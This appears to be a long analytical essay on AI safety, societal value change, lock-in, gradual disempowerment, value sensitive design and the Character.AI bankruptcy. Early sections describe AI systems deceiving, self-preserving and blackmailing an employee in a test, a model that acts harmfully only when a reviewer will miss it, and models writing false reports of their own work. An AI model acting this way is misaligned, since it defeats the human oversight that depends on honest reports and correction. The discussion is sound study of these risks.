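Some safety scientists are reluctant to discuss risk from AI itself. As noted above, *Unsafe at any AUC* dismisses questions about risk from future systems. In UniSC's *Safety at risk as people cling to five comforting AI myths* (2025), Paul Salmon, a professor of human factors, lists as a myth the idea "that AI technologies themselves create risk". Yet he also warns that AI systems have engaged in deceit, hacking and efforts to preserve themselves, and that such behaviour may harm people whether or not it is a sign of intelligence. He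 recommends controlling the interactions as well as the AI, which requires only the weak thesis.

In the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *A shrinking path to safety* (2023), Shannon Vallor and Ewa Luger similarly call safety "a human and social concern, not a technical one", but their next sentence includes technical approaches in what we need. One of their examples is the pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood. During the COVID pandemic, oximeters routinely failed to detect dangerously low levels in darker-skinned patients. The designers had paid too little attention to who the patients were, but those patients still needed a more accurate device.

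### What social safeguards assume

Pilots can cope with a bad forecast partly because the weather model's errors are unrelated to what the pilots will check. Most social safeguards depend in some way on errors being unrelated to the checks. Suppose an AI model does something harmful in 1 of every 100 tasks, and a human reviewer catches nine in ten of these cases, so harm gets through in 1 task in 1,000. If the model can predict what the reviewer will notice, and acts harmfully only when it predicts the reviewer will miss it, the reviewer may catch almost nothing. The rate then rises towards 1 in 100, even though the reviewer is as careful as before.

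A model like this would also damage the feedback people need to control a system. Companies increasingly let models write code, review it and report on the results. If the same model does the work and writes the report, an honest manager may approve something dangerous because the report is false. Hiring more managers would not help much if they all relied on the same report.

A capable model with unwanted goals would also bring those goals into every hospital, bank and ministry that used it, including the well-run ones, whereas a badly run hospital endangers its own patients. Many copies of the model might misbehave at once, so organisations that normally help one another in an emergency could all be in trouble.

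People still disagree about how likely this is. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study, found that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

Archer and Suhendra (2026) argue in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* that the idea of rogue AI is contradictory. They say a truly general intelligence would notice when carrying out a command literally had become absurd, and would stop to clarify it. They interpret incidents such as an Anthropic model blackmailing an employee in a test as evidence that the models are not yet general. But a system could understand what someone wants and still not do it. And if models really cannot step back from a plan in this way, they have a serious defect that changing the organisation around them would not remove.

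The weak thesis therefore holds, but the strong one is mostly wrong. Dobbe is probably right that nobody can certify a general-purpose model as safe for every use, but some requirements apply almost everywhere. A model should report truthfully what it has done, stop when its operators tell it to, and not interfere with monitoring. These are aims of alignment research, and a hospital cannot achieve them by reorganising its wards. The strong thesis is right only about some misuse. When a model lacks the context to recognise a request as harmful, most of the defence has to come from outside the model.

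A systems view also does not require ignoring the model. The post *Engineering a Safer World*, which shares its title with a book by Leveson, describes risk modelling at the UK AI Security Institute that started from one of her examples. The post is about loss of control over AI, a danger that some writers on system safety set aside.

### How much should "AI safety" cover?

If both kinds of work are necessary, it seems natural to put them in one field. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) propose that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. This definition includes work on both biased hiring software and human extinction. They compare this definition with two narrower ones, one limited to catastrophes from future systems and the other to the methods of safety engineering.

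They argue that limiting the field to catastrophes would separate problems that have the same cause. Language models can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text used to train them. Limiting the field to engineering would exclude philosophical work on what goals AI agents might have, as well as much work on governance. It would also neglect harm from autonomous agents, which has no counterpart in traditional safety engineering. That last point is also an objection to the strong thesis, which relies heavily on lessons from machines that had no goals of their own.

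Harding and Kirk-Giannini advise AI companies not to have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and they want the two groups of researchers to publish in the same places. Their argument that this would reduce harm is less convincing. They compare an imagined research community that ranks projects purely by how much harm they are likely to prevent with communities that automatically give some projects low priority. The first would prevent more harm almost by definition, but real funders have no good way to compare research on extinction with research on bias. Harding and Kirk-Giannini suspect that work on catastrophes will not turn out to deserve priority, but they give no estimate to support this.

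A broad definition of safety also invites the complaint that it covers everything. In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) start from a common engineering definition, in which a safe system poses no unacceptable risk of harm to health, property or the environment. They find that "safety" in AI has spread to new kinds of harm, such as systemic injustice and human extinction, and milder ones, such as effects on mood. After the 2023 AI Safety Summit, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched safety to include "pretty much all values under the sun".

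Some of the stretching was deliberate. According to *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, people worried about extinction adopted the term "AI safety" around 2015 partly to make their concern more respectable, by grouping it with problems like keeping self-driving cars from crashing. When the term became too broad for them, they began to say "existential safety".

Fearnley and Habli do not decide whether the expansion is good overall. It can make developers state which harms they have and have not considered, but it can also make it easier for companies to present ordinary improvements in capability as progress on safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer the charge that their definition is trivial by listing what it excludes, including whether those who hold power through AI do so legitimately and how to do justice to people whom AI has already harmed. These exclusions give the field a boundary,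 but a clear boundary may still leave researchers without guidance on what to do first.

The same complaint applies to the word "sociotechnical". Nearly every harm has both social and technical causes, so calling a harm sociotechnical rules out very little. Sociotechnical methods are more useful because they can help people find particular faults, as at the fertiliser plant and in the algorithm that ranked patients by cost. Dobbe's advice to use simpler models in safety-critical work is also specific enough that it could be shown to be wrong, since a simpler model may do the job worse.

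None of these methods is enough on its own to set priorities. A hospital that can afford more nurses or a better sepsis model, but not both, still needs to estimate how many patients each would save.

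## What would it mean to preserve a society's values?

People who want AI to leave their society's values intact may disagree about what that means. Some want people to keep valuing what they value now, such as privacy or family life. Others want people to keep the means to debate their values and change their minds. These aims can conflict. For example, a law that made it a crime to campaign against privacy would protect a present value by stopping people from reconsidering it.

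### A society that stopped in 1800

Suppose Britain had kept its values unchanged since 1800. At that time, merchants could legally ship enslaved Africans across the Atlantic, and planters in the Caribbean colonies could own them. A wife's earnings belonged to her husband. Courts could impose the death penalty for about two hundred offences, many of them kinds of theft. Hardly anyone today wishes the British had kept these values, and we are unlikely to be the first generation whose values need no correction.

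Freezing the values of 1800 would also have meant deciding what they were. About 390,000 people had signed petitions against the slave trade in 1792, so anyone freezing those values would have had to take a side in an ongoing dispute.

Preserving procedures gives a better result. Petitions, pamphlets and votes in Parliament helped end the British slave trade in 1807 and slavery in most British colonies in the 1830s. But the procedures of 1800 were also flawed, because women and most men had no vote and enslaved people had no say. Some of the pressure for abolition came from outside those procedures, including a huge revolt in Jamaica in 1831–32. So people need to be able to revise the procedures too. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) similarly describes human control over the future as a "collective capacity to set and reset goals".

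This reading favors some values over others. People cannot reconsider their values if critics go to prison or if nobody can find out what is happening, so the reading commits a society to something like free speech and to giving those affected a say. It also leaves out some losses. If a community's young people freely give up its language, their grandparents lose something they cared about deeply, even though nobody has done anything wrong. Preserving the ability to revise values is only part of what people want, but it is the part a society can insist on without claiming to be right about everything else.

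### Lock-in and drift

A society that perfectly preserved the content of its values would be in value lock-in, a state in which nobody can revise those values for a very long time. Lock-in is a central worry in the philosopher William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022), and one of his examples is ancient China. The first Qin emperor suppressed rival schools of thought, but his dynasty soon collapsed. The Han dynasty later promoted Confucianism, which influenced Chinese government for most of the next two thousand years.

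Even Confucianism changed a lot in that time, because it depended on people. Rulers die, their successors read the old texts differently, and invaders bring new ideas. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any mental work a person can, could remove these sources of change. A regime could store a detailed record of its values, with enough backup copies to prevent errors. In new situations, it could ask an AI system what the founders would have wanted. If the AI systems that enforced its rules began to change, it could replace them with fresh copies. And if no rival had comparable power, no outsider could force it to change. They conclude that such a regime could last for millions of years.

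This is an argument that lock-in is possible, not that it is likely. It depends on the assumptions that engineers learn to give AI systems lasting goals, that one power or alliance becomes dominant, and that its leaders want to bind everyone who comes after them. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, a writer who had relied on the idea of lock-in called his own treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". Finnveden and his co-authors have since filled in much of the reasoning, but it can't be checked against history because no past society has been nearly that stable.

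*What is lock-in?* collects several definitions. Riedel's requires a single AGI-based agency, with unchanging values, at the top of the world order. A looser definition counts any property of the world that will very probably last for a very long time. Under this definition, lock-in can be good, since a permanent end to slavery would qualify. It can also happen without a ruler, for example if countries or companies get stuck in a competition that none of them can risk leaving.

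That possibility raises the opposite worry, that values will drift under pressures nobody endorses. A video service might test thousands of small changes and keep those that hold viewers longest. After some years, its viewers may have different ideas about what is funny, shocking or normal, although neither they nor the engineers intended this.

The obvious remedies for lock-in and drift work against each other. Rules strict enough to prevent all drift could lock values in, while a society that leaves everything open has no defence against drift. Both dangers take away people's chance to decide, since lock-in can prevent them from revising their values when they want to, and drift changes their values without anyone having considered the matter.

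### How technology changes morals

New technology has often changed what people think is right, and not always for the worse. Philosophers call this technomoral change, a term they associate with the Dutch philosopher Tsjalling Swierstra. *Understanding Technology-Induced Value Change* (van de Poel and Kudina, 2022) describes values as tools for evaluating situations that people carry over from earlier experience and partly share. A technology can create a situation that existing values do not fit. People then have to work out what to do, and their answer may become part of the values they bring to later situations.

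*Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change* (Danaher and Sætra, 2023) identifies six ways technology changes moral values, and groups them by whether the technology affects how people make moral decisions, relate to one another, or perceive a situation. The history of brain death involves all three kinds of effect.

Before mechanical ventilators, a person whose brain stopped working also stopped breathing, and their heart stopped within minutes. Doctors did not need to ask which of these events was death. From the 1950s, ventilators could keep the heart beating in patients whose brains would never recover. Doctors and families now had to decide whether to switch off the machine, and it was unclear whether doing so would break the rule against killing. In December 1967, a surgeon in South Africa performed the first human heart transplant. These patients' organs could now save strangers, which gave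 other people an interest in when doctors declared the patients dead.

In 1968 a committee at Harvard recommended treating the permanent loss of brain function as death, because keeping such patients on machines burdened families and hospitals, and because the old definition could cause controversy over obtaining organs. People came to accept that a body could be legally dead while still warm and breathing.

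Van de Poel and two co-authors use brain death, the contraceptive pill and the early pregnancy test to argue that moral uncertainty is a large part of what makes a technology disruptive. With brain death, people who agreed about the morality of killing could still be unsure what the ventilator had done to the patient. *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change* adds, in reply to Danaher and Sætra, that a technology's moral effects can depend on the concepts people use to interpret it. Even with ventilators, surgeons could remove a beating heart only once the law had a concept of death that allowed it.

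Countries dealt with the same machine differently. Most American states adopted a version of a 1981 model law that recognises brain death, but New Jersey lets people refuse the definition on religious grounds. In Japan, a heart transplant in 1968 led to a criminal investigation of the surgeon, and the public argued about brain death for almost thirty years. A 1997 law then recognised it only for people who had agreed in writing to donate their organs. This case fits well with an image that Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, borrows from the historian Alex Roland, in which a technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

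It is hard to say whether the Americans preserved their values, because they kept the rule against killing but changed their minds about who counted as alive. Lists of their values drawn up in 1950 and 1990 might look the same, and would not show this change.

### Telling legitimate change from erosion

A change is not legitimate just because the people who live with the result approve of it. They approve of abolition, but successful indoctrination also produces people who approve. *Memetic Capture* (2026) calls this the reflexivity problem. Culture shapes the preferences people use to judge culture, so a harmful shift may feel to them like a change in what they want. This is a problem for any method that asks the public which values an AI model should follow. Asking the earlier generation instead can block good changes. If the people of 1800 had been given a veto, they would probably have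 prevented votes for women.

A better test may be whether people would still accept a change in values if they knew how it came about. Many Britons turned against the slave trade after campaigners showed them how traders packed people into ships, and knowing that this changed their minds gives them no reason to change back. A man who discovers that his opinions hardened because a news feed showed him whatever kept him scrolling may well want to reconsider them. The test is less decisive for brain death. The Harvard committee was open about the demand for organs, but people can still disagree about whether that was a good reason for a new definition or a source of bias. Thorough enough indoctrination would also pass the test, because people judge the causes of their beliefs using other beliefs, which indoctrination can also shape.

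A third possible criterion is whether people who object can still say so, organise, and have a realistic chance of reversing the change. New Jersey's rule does well by this criterion. So does Japan's, because nobody has to accept the new definition for themselves. Reversibility doesn't show that a new value is correct, since a cruel policy may be easy to repeal, and most people would want the abolition of slavery to be very hard to reverse. But people who disagree about values can still agree on whether a change is reversible, and can find out before it is too late.

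*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and will never again have a realistic way to restore it. The word "realistic" matters because, as the paper points out, people could keep formal authority after losing effective influence. A parliament might keep the legal right to switch off the AI systems that run the tax office, the courts and the power grid, but be unable to use it because nobody remembers how to do the work.

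### Gradual disempowerment

In 2025 Kulveit and colleagues argued that humanity could reach this condition without any AI system trying to seize power. They called the process gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces the human participation that all three depend on.

The argument begins with the claim that institutions serve people partly because of elections, laws and the consciences of officials, and partly because they need people. A government needs people to staff its ministries, fight its wars and pay its taxes. In the United States, taxes on individual incomes and payrolls supply most federal revenue, so mass unemployment would hurt the government as well as the unemployed. Firms need workers, who can strike or leave. Culture has also depended on people being able to support themselves, because a movement whose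 members all stopped working would not last long.

If AI systems can do most of this work better and more cheaply, firms that replace their staff can undercut those that don't, and a ministry or army that relies on slow human decisions may fall behind its rivals. Each replacement can be sensible for whoever makes it. But a government that gets its revenue from a few AI companies has less to lose by neglecting its citizens' health and education, as some rulers with oil wealth have done, though it may still look after them out of principle or habit.

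Losses in one area also make it harder to repair losses in another. People without wages have less money for campaigns and newspapers, and a government that does not depend on their work has less reason to protect their incomes. If AI systems also produce most of what people read and watch, people may come to see these losses as normal.

Alignment in the ordinary sense would not prevent a general loss of influence. A firm's AI system would do what the firm wanted, a ministry's would do what the ministry wanted, and every user might be satisfied. The loss would be an emergent property, like the extra work at the Durham coal face.

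### Could people own the machines?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critic finds the economic part of this argument unconvincing. People may stop earning wages, but somebody will own the AI systems, and all the income will go to human owners unless the systems earn wages themselves, which governments could tax at more than 50 percent. Truthful AI advisers could invest people's money well and warn them if they were losing control. The critic accepts that only a small fraction of people own much capital, so he expects power to concentrate among those few rather than everyone to lose it. He doubts that the handful of people who run the leading states and AI companies would let themselves be disempowered if researchers solve alignment. He guesses that this outcome is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

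People can own shares and receive the returns, however, while having little say in what the companies do. Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025) note in *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* that many small investors hold shares through mutual funds, whose managers cast the votes without knowing much about what the investors want. Taxing AI would help people without shares, but only while the government still has some reason to spend the money on them.

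Perhaps everyone could have a personal AI system to represent their interests. Kulveit and colleagues recommend this, but *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement*, a reply from their side of the debate, explains why it may not be enough. Companies and governments will have AI systems as well, and can spend far more on them. At present a clever individual can sometimes outwit a large company because the company also relies on human brains, but a cheap personal assistant would probably lose to the most expensive AI system on the market. A company can also direct its many AI systems towards one goal, whereas citizens' systems would start out with different goals. The post concludes that people will still need something like a state committed to empowering them. A commenter replies that AI representatives with shared values might coordinate much better than human negotiators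 do, so companies' advantage may be smaller than it looks, but nobody has good evidence either way.

The two sides also use "aligned" differently. If it means that a system does what its user or developer approves of, gradual disempowerment could happen with aligned AI. If it means that a system protects humanity's long-term interests, widespread disempowerment would show that the systems were not aligned.

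If a few hundred people decide everything, humans are still in control, but everyone else has lost the means of revising their society's values. The critic has therefore conceded much of what matters for preserving values. The difference between control by a few people and control by no one matters more for remedies. A court or legislature can name and restrain a few powerful owners, at least early on. If competition is pushing everyone the same way, it is harder to know whom to restrain.

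The critic also doubts that handing over decisions is always bad, because people are often selfish or incompetent and refusing help from well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake. That seems right, and people already delegate to doctors and accountants, though a patient can change doctors. Whether delegation to AI erodes human control again depends largely on whether people can realistically take the decisions back.

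### Would people resist?

Law and elections will not vanish just because AI does most of the work, and people who are losing out tend to fight back. Jedlička criticises Kulveit and colleagues for including feedback that makes disempowerment worse but none that slows it down. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly to demand rules on AI. Many workers threatened by AI are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than the machine-breakers were. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge, with the European Union perhaps better able to cushion job losses because of its stronger social protections. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* adds that a slow process gives people time to understand it and respond, with AI to help them.

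These are good reasons to doubt that disempowerment would be smooth or the same everywhere, but weaker reasons to expect resistance to succeed. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effect of machine-breaking was often short-lived. The screenwriters had power because studios needed scripts, and AI may remove that kind of need. Resistance could therefore be most effective early, when the problem is hardest to see. Competition between countries may also put a cautious one at a disadvantage, although a large market like the EU can often make foreign companies follow its rules.

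### Were people ever in control?

Markets and governments were hard to control long before computers. *Shoggoths amongst us* (2023) describes modern history as the growth of social technologies that are alien to small communities but handle complexity far better. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi develop this idea in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026). They compare AI to markets, bureaucracies and democracy, which let huge numbers of people coordinate by reducing a complicated world to simple summaries such as prices, official categories and votes. Every summary leaves something out, and the omission can benefit one group at another's expense. They write that these systems are "regularly indifferent, and sometimes inimical" to what particular people want.

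One example comes from nineteenth-century Chicago, where merchants sorted grain into grades so that buyers could trade without inspecting every load. The owners of the elevators that stored the grain learned to mix just enough good grain into bad to reach a better grade, and made money at the farmers' expense. The farmers felt robbed but struggled to organise against rules that looked purely technical.

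Even if people were never fully in control of their society, they could still lose the partial control they have to AI. Illinois put grain inspection in Chicago under state authority in 1871, after farmers had pressed for regulation. Those farmers could vote, and the grain elevators were worthless without their grain. Bureaucracies likewise had to employ people, who could refuse an order or tell a newspaper about it. An AI system that replaced those employees might do neither, so it could end the dependence on people that has always constrained markets and bureaucracies.

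Farrell and Shalizi would dispute that AI can replace officials as neatly as this. They argue that much of a bureaucracy's work is to reconcile goals that have no common measure, such as helping the unemployed quickly and stimulating the economy, so there is no best answer for an algorithm to find. They add that statistical models do worst in rare cases, where an experienced official may notice that a rule does not fit. And if leaders judge their subordinates by reports from language models, the subordinates will learn to manipulate the models' inputs.

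These are strong reasons to expect that replacing officials with AI would have bad results, but governments may do it anyway. Farrell and Shalizi describe how DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting programme, applied language models to open-ended government tasks, "often very badly". Human officials cannot find a correct answer to a political trade-off either, and a model that makes the choice cheaply may be good enough for a minister who wants to save money. Their argument does undermine the idea of perfectly obedient machinery passing orders down from the top. Disempowerment by AI might instead be a muddle in which nobody, including the people nominally in charge, gets what they want.

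### What would count as evidence?

Gradual disempowerment would produce changes like a fall in workers' share of national income. The US share fell in 2026, when employees' pay and benefits came to roughly half of gross domestic income.

The fall in labour's share is ambiguous for several reasons. The share can fall while pay rises. If total income grows by 4 percent and pay by 3 percent, a 50 percent share drops to about 49.5 percent. Total income also includes an allowance for equipment wearing out, so building many data centres with short-lived chips can lower labour's share without replacing any workers. The share had also been declining for decades before companies used language models. Even a fall caused by AI would measure income rather than influence, because people with small incomes can still win elections and well-paid people can lose the ability to change anything.

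Better evidence would follow the mechanism more closely, as in these examples.

| What to track | What disempowerment would predict | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes on wages as a share of government revenue | The share falls, and governments then spend less on citizens' health and education | A deliberate move towards taxing capital, or an ageing population |
| Strikes | Firms keep running without the strikers and concede less | Weak unions or a recession |
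| Public opinion and new laws | Policies supported by most people pass less often than before | Polarisation or the influence of wealthy donors |
| Decisions handed to AI | Organisations try to take decisions back and cannot | A temporary shortage of trained staff |

A change in any single row would not be convincing, but the case would be much stronger if the rows changed together, and changed most in the countries and industries that had replaced the most people.

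Changes in culture are harder to detect. If people's preferences shift along with the culture, they may say in surveys that they are content even if they have lost values they once held. But if researchers treat both contentment and complaint as signs of disempowerment, no survey result could be evidence against disempowerment. They could partly avoid this problem by recording what people value now and later comparing how those values have changed in groups that use AI to different degrees.

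*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment in real conversations with AI systems, also suggests comparing the values expressed in the work of human-AI teams with those expressed in the work of people without AI. If these values differ systematically, but human-AI teams win business because they are faster or better, more and more of the economy will reflect the values of those teams. Researchers could test for such a difference by giving both groups the same commissions. The study distinguishes a person's disempowerment in a particular situation from gradual disempowerment, which is more permanent and pervasive, so even many worrying conversations would not establish that a society had lost control.

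The last row of the table is the easiest to test on purpose. A tax office could have its staff work for a week without AI, or overturn a sample of automated decisions and see whether the changes take effect. The results would be most useful if the office ran the first trial while it still had experienced staff, as a baseline for later trials.

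## Can values be designed into a technology before its effects are known?

A tax office that practises working without AI protects a value through its routines. Engineers could try to protect values earlier, when they design a product. This can succeed only if the design affects which values people serve when they use the product, and some philosophers deny that objects carry values.

### Do bridges and machines have politics?

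Some overpasses on the parkways of Long Island, New York, leave as little as nine feet of clearance at the kerb. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), the political theorist Langdon Winner argued that Robert Moses, who directed much of New York's public building for decades, chose this height to keep out buses. Poor and Black New Yorkers, who mostly used public transport, would then struggle to reach Jones Beach, a park Moses had built. Historians have since disputed the story. One critic, Bernward Joerges, pointed out that the authorities already banned buses from the parkways, so low overpasses were not needed to keep them out.

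Winner gives better examples, such as Cyrus McCormick's reaper factory in Chicago. In the 1880s, the factory spent about $500,000 on new moulding machines that made worse castings at a higher cost. But unskilled workers could run them, so McCormick could get rid of the skilled men who had organised a union. He abandoned the machines after three years, when the union was gone.

Nobody seems to have planned the social effects of the mechanical tomato harvester, which researchers at the University of California developed from the late 1940s. Each machine cost more than $50,000, so only large farms could use one. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, although they grew more tomatoes in total. An estimated 32,000 jobs had disappeared by the late 1970s.

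The philosopher Joseph Pitt defends the opposite view, that only people have values. Miller reconstructs his argument in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*. Pitt argues that if an object contained values in any interesting sense, we could find them by examining it, and we can't. A drawing of one of Moses's overpasses would show its height and the depth of the roadbed, but nothing in the drawing would mark either number as a value. People also see different values in the same object. A university president may see a football stadium as a source of prestige, while a player sees it as a step towards a professional career, so it is unclear whose value the stadium would contain.

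Miller replies that values can be present without being obvious, as when a city puts bars across its benches so homeless people can't lie down. He proposes that an object embodies a value if it performs a value-laden function, needs certain physical features to perform it well, and has those features for no other good reason. This test requires some judgement, since a council could say that the bars help elderly people stand up.

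Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes propose a different test, under which an object embodies a value if its makers designed it for that value and using it properly promotes the value because of that design. A sea dike, for example, embodies safety. A pacemaker that doesn't work fails the test, however good its makers' intentions. The tomato harvester doesn't embody large-scale farming, because nobody designed it for that. Yet Winner says it embodies the social order it helped to create. In cases like this, van de Poel says, designers who learn that their product keeps causing a harm acquire a duty to redesign it.

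Much of this dispute is about what "embody" means. Pitt can accept that a low bridge stops a tall bus, and Winner never denied that a person chose the height. Designers need only the causal claim that some features make some outcomes easier or harder, and the harvester is good evidence for it. Winner also distinguishes the decision to adopt a technology from decisions about its features, such as the electronic sorters later added to the harvester. People who lose the argument over adoption may still gain a lot by influencing the features.

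### From a value to a design requirement

Value sensitive design is the best-known method for making such choices deliberately. Batya Friedman and her colleagues began developing it in the 1980s, in research on how people use computers. In *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, Friedman, Kahn and Borning divide the work into three kinds of investigation, which designers repeat as they learn more. In conceptual investigations, designers ask who will be affected, including people who never use the product, and what the relevant values mean. In empirical investigations, they study what people want and how they behave, which may differ. In technical investigations, they examine how a product's features help or hinder each value, and build new features that support those values.

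An early project concerned cookies, the small files that websites store on a visitor's computer. The team first worked out what informed consent requires online, such as telling users about the likely benefits and harms and giving them a real chance to refuse. They then compared five years of web browsers against these criteria. As of 1999, browsers still accepted every cookie by default. The team built a version of the Mozilla browser that listed each new cookie in a coloured sidebar, where users could click for details. After tests during this work, they added a criterion they had missed, that the software should distract people as little as possible. They warned that people who get too many requests for consent will start answering without thinking.

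Words like "privacy" are too vague for an engineer to build from. Van de Poel (2024), in *Design for values*, recommends a three-level "values hierarchy". Values are at the top, norms in the middle define what respecting each value means in a particular setting, and design requirements at the bottom specify what the product must do. Designers can also start with an existing requirement and ask what it is for. IoF2020's *How do we integrate these values in our solution?*, a guide from a European project on farming technology, notes that no level follows logically from the one above. Two sensible teams could therefore start from the same value and build different products.

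Suppose a company offers AI companions, chatbots with a personality that users talk to as they might to a friend, and many of its users are teenagers. It might fill in the hierarchy like this.

| Value | Norm | Design requirement | What it conflicts with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection | Someone who can help should find out when a child is in danger | Software scans chats for signs of self-harm and alerts a parent | Privacy, because a parent may read what the child meant to keep secret |
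| Autonomy | The companion should not manipulate a young person's choices | It never pleads with users to stay, and they can erase its memory | Protection, because a child can erase signs of growing danger |
| Privacy | What a child says should not reach people with no business knowing it | The company deletes chats after 30 days | Protection, because nobody can later work out what went wrong |

The company also can't treat children differently unless it knows which users are children, and finding out may mean asking everyone, including adults, for an identity document or a face scan.

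The conflict over alerts could be serious. Suppose the service has a million young users, of whom 1,000 are in danger in a given month. The software correctly flags 900 of them, but it also wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. That makes 9,990 false alarms, so only about one alert in twelve is correct. Thousands of parents would be frightened needlessly, and some would learn things their children had good reason to hide. For example, a boy's hostile parents could find out that he is gay. Once teenagers knew about the alerts, those most in need of help might stop mentioning that they were in danger.

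Van de Poel describes four ways to deal with conflicting values. Designers can weigh them on a common scale, set a minimum for each, reinterpret one so that the conflict goes away, or invent something new. Reinterpretation looks promising here because privacy has at least three meanings: secrecy, control over who learns what, and keeping information within the setting where people think it belongs. Patients, for example, expect a doctor but not an employer to see their records. If the company adopts the last meaning, it could send alerts to trained counsellors, who would contact a family only when the danger seemed serious. Handling the 10,890 alerts at 20 minutes each would take about 24 full-time counsellors. This would resolve much of the moral conflict, but the company might decide not to pay their wages.

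There is little evidence that these methods work. Van de Poel, who favours them, finds few good examples of projects that handled several values from start to finish and whose results were then systematically evaluated. He also says there is no good way to check whether a design embeds the values its makers intended. He suggests saying "design for privacy" instead of "privacy by design", since no design will solve every privacy problem.

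### Choices that calculation cannot settle

The company still has to decide how sensitive the alerts should be. If it flags more chats, it will find more children in danger and expose more private conversations. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) argue in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* that formal methods cannot settle such a decision, because often there is no standard for developers to discover. They compare the problem to the puzzle of how many grains of sand make a heap. Someone who thinks there is an exact number will look for more information, but that won't help if "heap" has no exact boundary.

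They criticise three common responses to vagueness about safety. The first is to learn people's preferences from their behaviour. But a teenager who talks to a companion until three in the morning may not think this is good for her, and learning from her behaviour means watching her. The second is to refuse the technology altogether, which may be right for some products but leaves open what an acceptable companion would be like. The third is to aim for equitable outcomes, for example by making the alerts equally accurate for boys and girls, but such alerts could still be far too sensitive, or not sensitive enough, for both.

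Dobbe and colleagues borrow the idea of a hard choice from the philosopher Ruth Chang. Two options are "on a par" if they are about equally important, but neither is better and they aren't exactly equal. For example, a designer might be unable to choose between alerting parents and alerting counsellors. If the two options were exactly equal, a tiny improvement to one, such as saving a minute of staff time, ought to decide the matter, but most people who were torn before would still be torn.

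This doesn't prove that the options are on a par, because the designer may not know which is better. Someone who can't tell which of two suitcases is heavier will still be unsure after adding a sock to one, even though one of them is heavier. In practice, it is worth finding out which facts would change her mind. A trial could measure how many children each system helps, but not how much exposure of private conversations is acceptable for each child helped.

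Calculation can also rule out some options. If counsellors help as many children as parents do, at the same cost and with fewer people reading private chats, the company can drop the parental alerts without deciding how much privacy is worth.

Dobbe and colleagues want developers to set up channels through which the people affected can help shape the remaining criteria. They emphasize dissent, meaning objections to the terms of the whole design. A survey asking teenagers how quickly parents should get an alert, for example, gives them no way to say that parents should not get one. The framework is conceptual, as they acknowledge, and listening doesn't settle what to do if parents and teenagers still disagree. Some AI companies have let members of the public vote on the principles their models follow, but children, who have the most at stake here, usually can't vote.

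### What happened at Character.AI

Former Google researchers founded Character.AI in 2021. Its users create and share chatbots with distinct personalities. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old boy in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after a breakdown closely tied to a romantic and sexual relationship with one of these characters. A wrongful death lawsuit followed, and several states began investigations. *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (Giella) reports that in 2025 the company stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots, a step it called more conservative than those of its peers. The company settled several lawsuits in 2026 and filed for bankruptcy on 12 October.

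There is no sign that the company used value sensitive design, so this case is not a good test of the method. The public record also doesn't establish whether the lawsuits or the limits on minors contributed to the company's bankruptcy.

The bankruptcy showed how weak a protection can be when it depends on the company that adopted it. Forty attorneys general intervened in the case, objecting that the company's voluntary limits on minors were incomplete and that a buyer could reverse them, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Their coalition, which grew to 42, later said that the company held the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. The company had promised users that it would never sell their data, according to attorneys general quoted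 in Constantin's *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (2026). In the hierarchy, that promise is a norm with no design requirement beneath it. Deleting chats after a month would have left much less data to dispute.

The objections may have had some effect. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company said on 2 December that a buyer had bid more than $32 million for the platform and that the sale would exclude the accounts and data of under-18s. It would include adults' chat histories so that adults could keep using their accounts. The company denied that this amounted to selling data to a data buyer, and said the new owner would keep its safety and privacy standards. The court was due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December.

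The adults' chats involve a real conflict of values. Someone who has talked to the same character for two years may be upset if the character's memory is erased, and may be just as upset to learn that an investment firm's new subsidiary has the transcripts. The company could have asked each user to choose, but building that choice into the service in 2021 would have been easier than adding it during a bankruptcy.

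### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this general problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, people can still control a technology, but they don't know enough about its harmful effects to justify controlling it. By the time the effects are clear, control has become expensive and slow.

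A technology becomes hard to change because other things adapt to it. Once people have cars, they take jobs and buy houses that they can't reach without one, so a city that later wants less traffic also has to change where people live and work. AI may make this problem worse. Van de Poel argues in *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences* that AI systems are more prone to unintended effects and harder to control than older sociotechnical systems because they learn and evolve. But a company that runs a chatbot on its own computers can change it for every user overnight, and nobody can change a bridge that quickly. The company loses that ability if it publishes the model for anyone to download.

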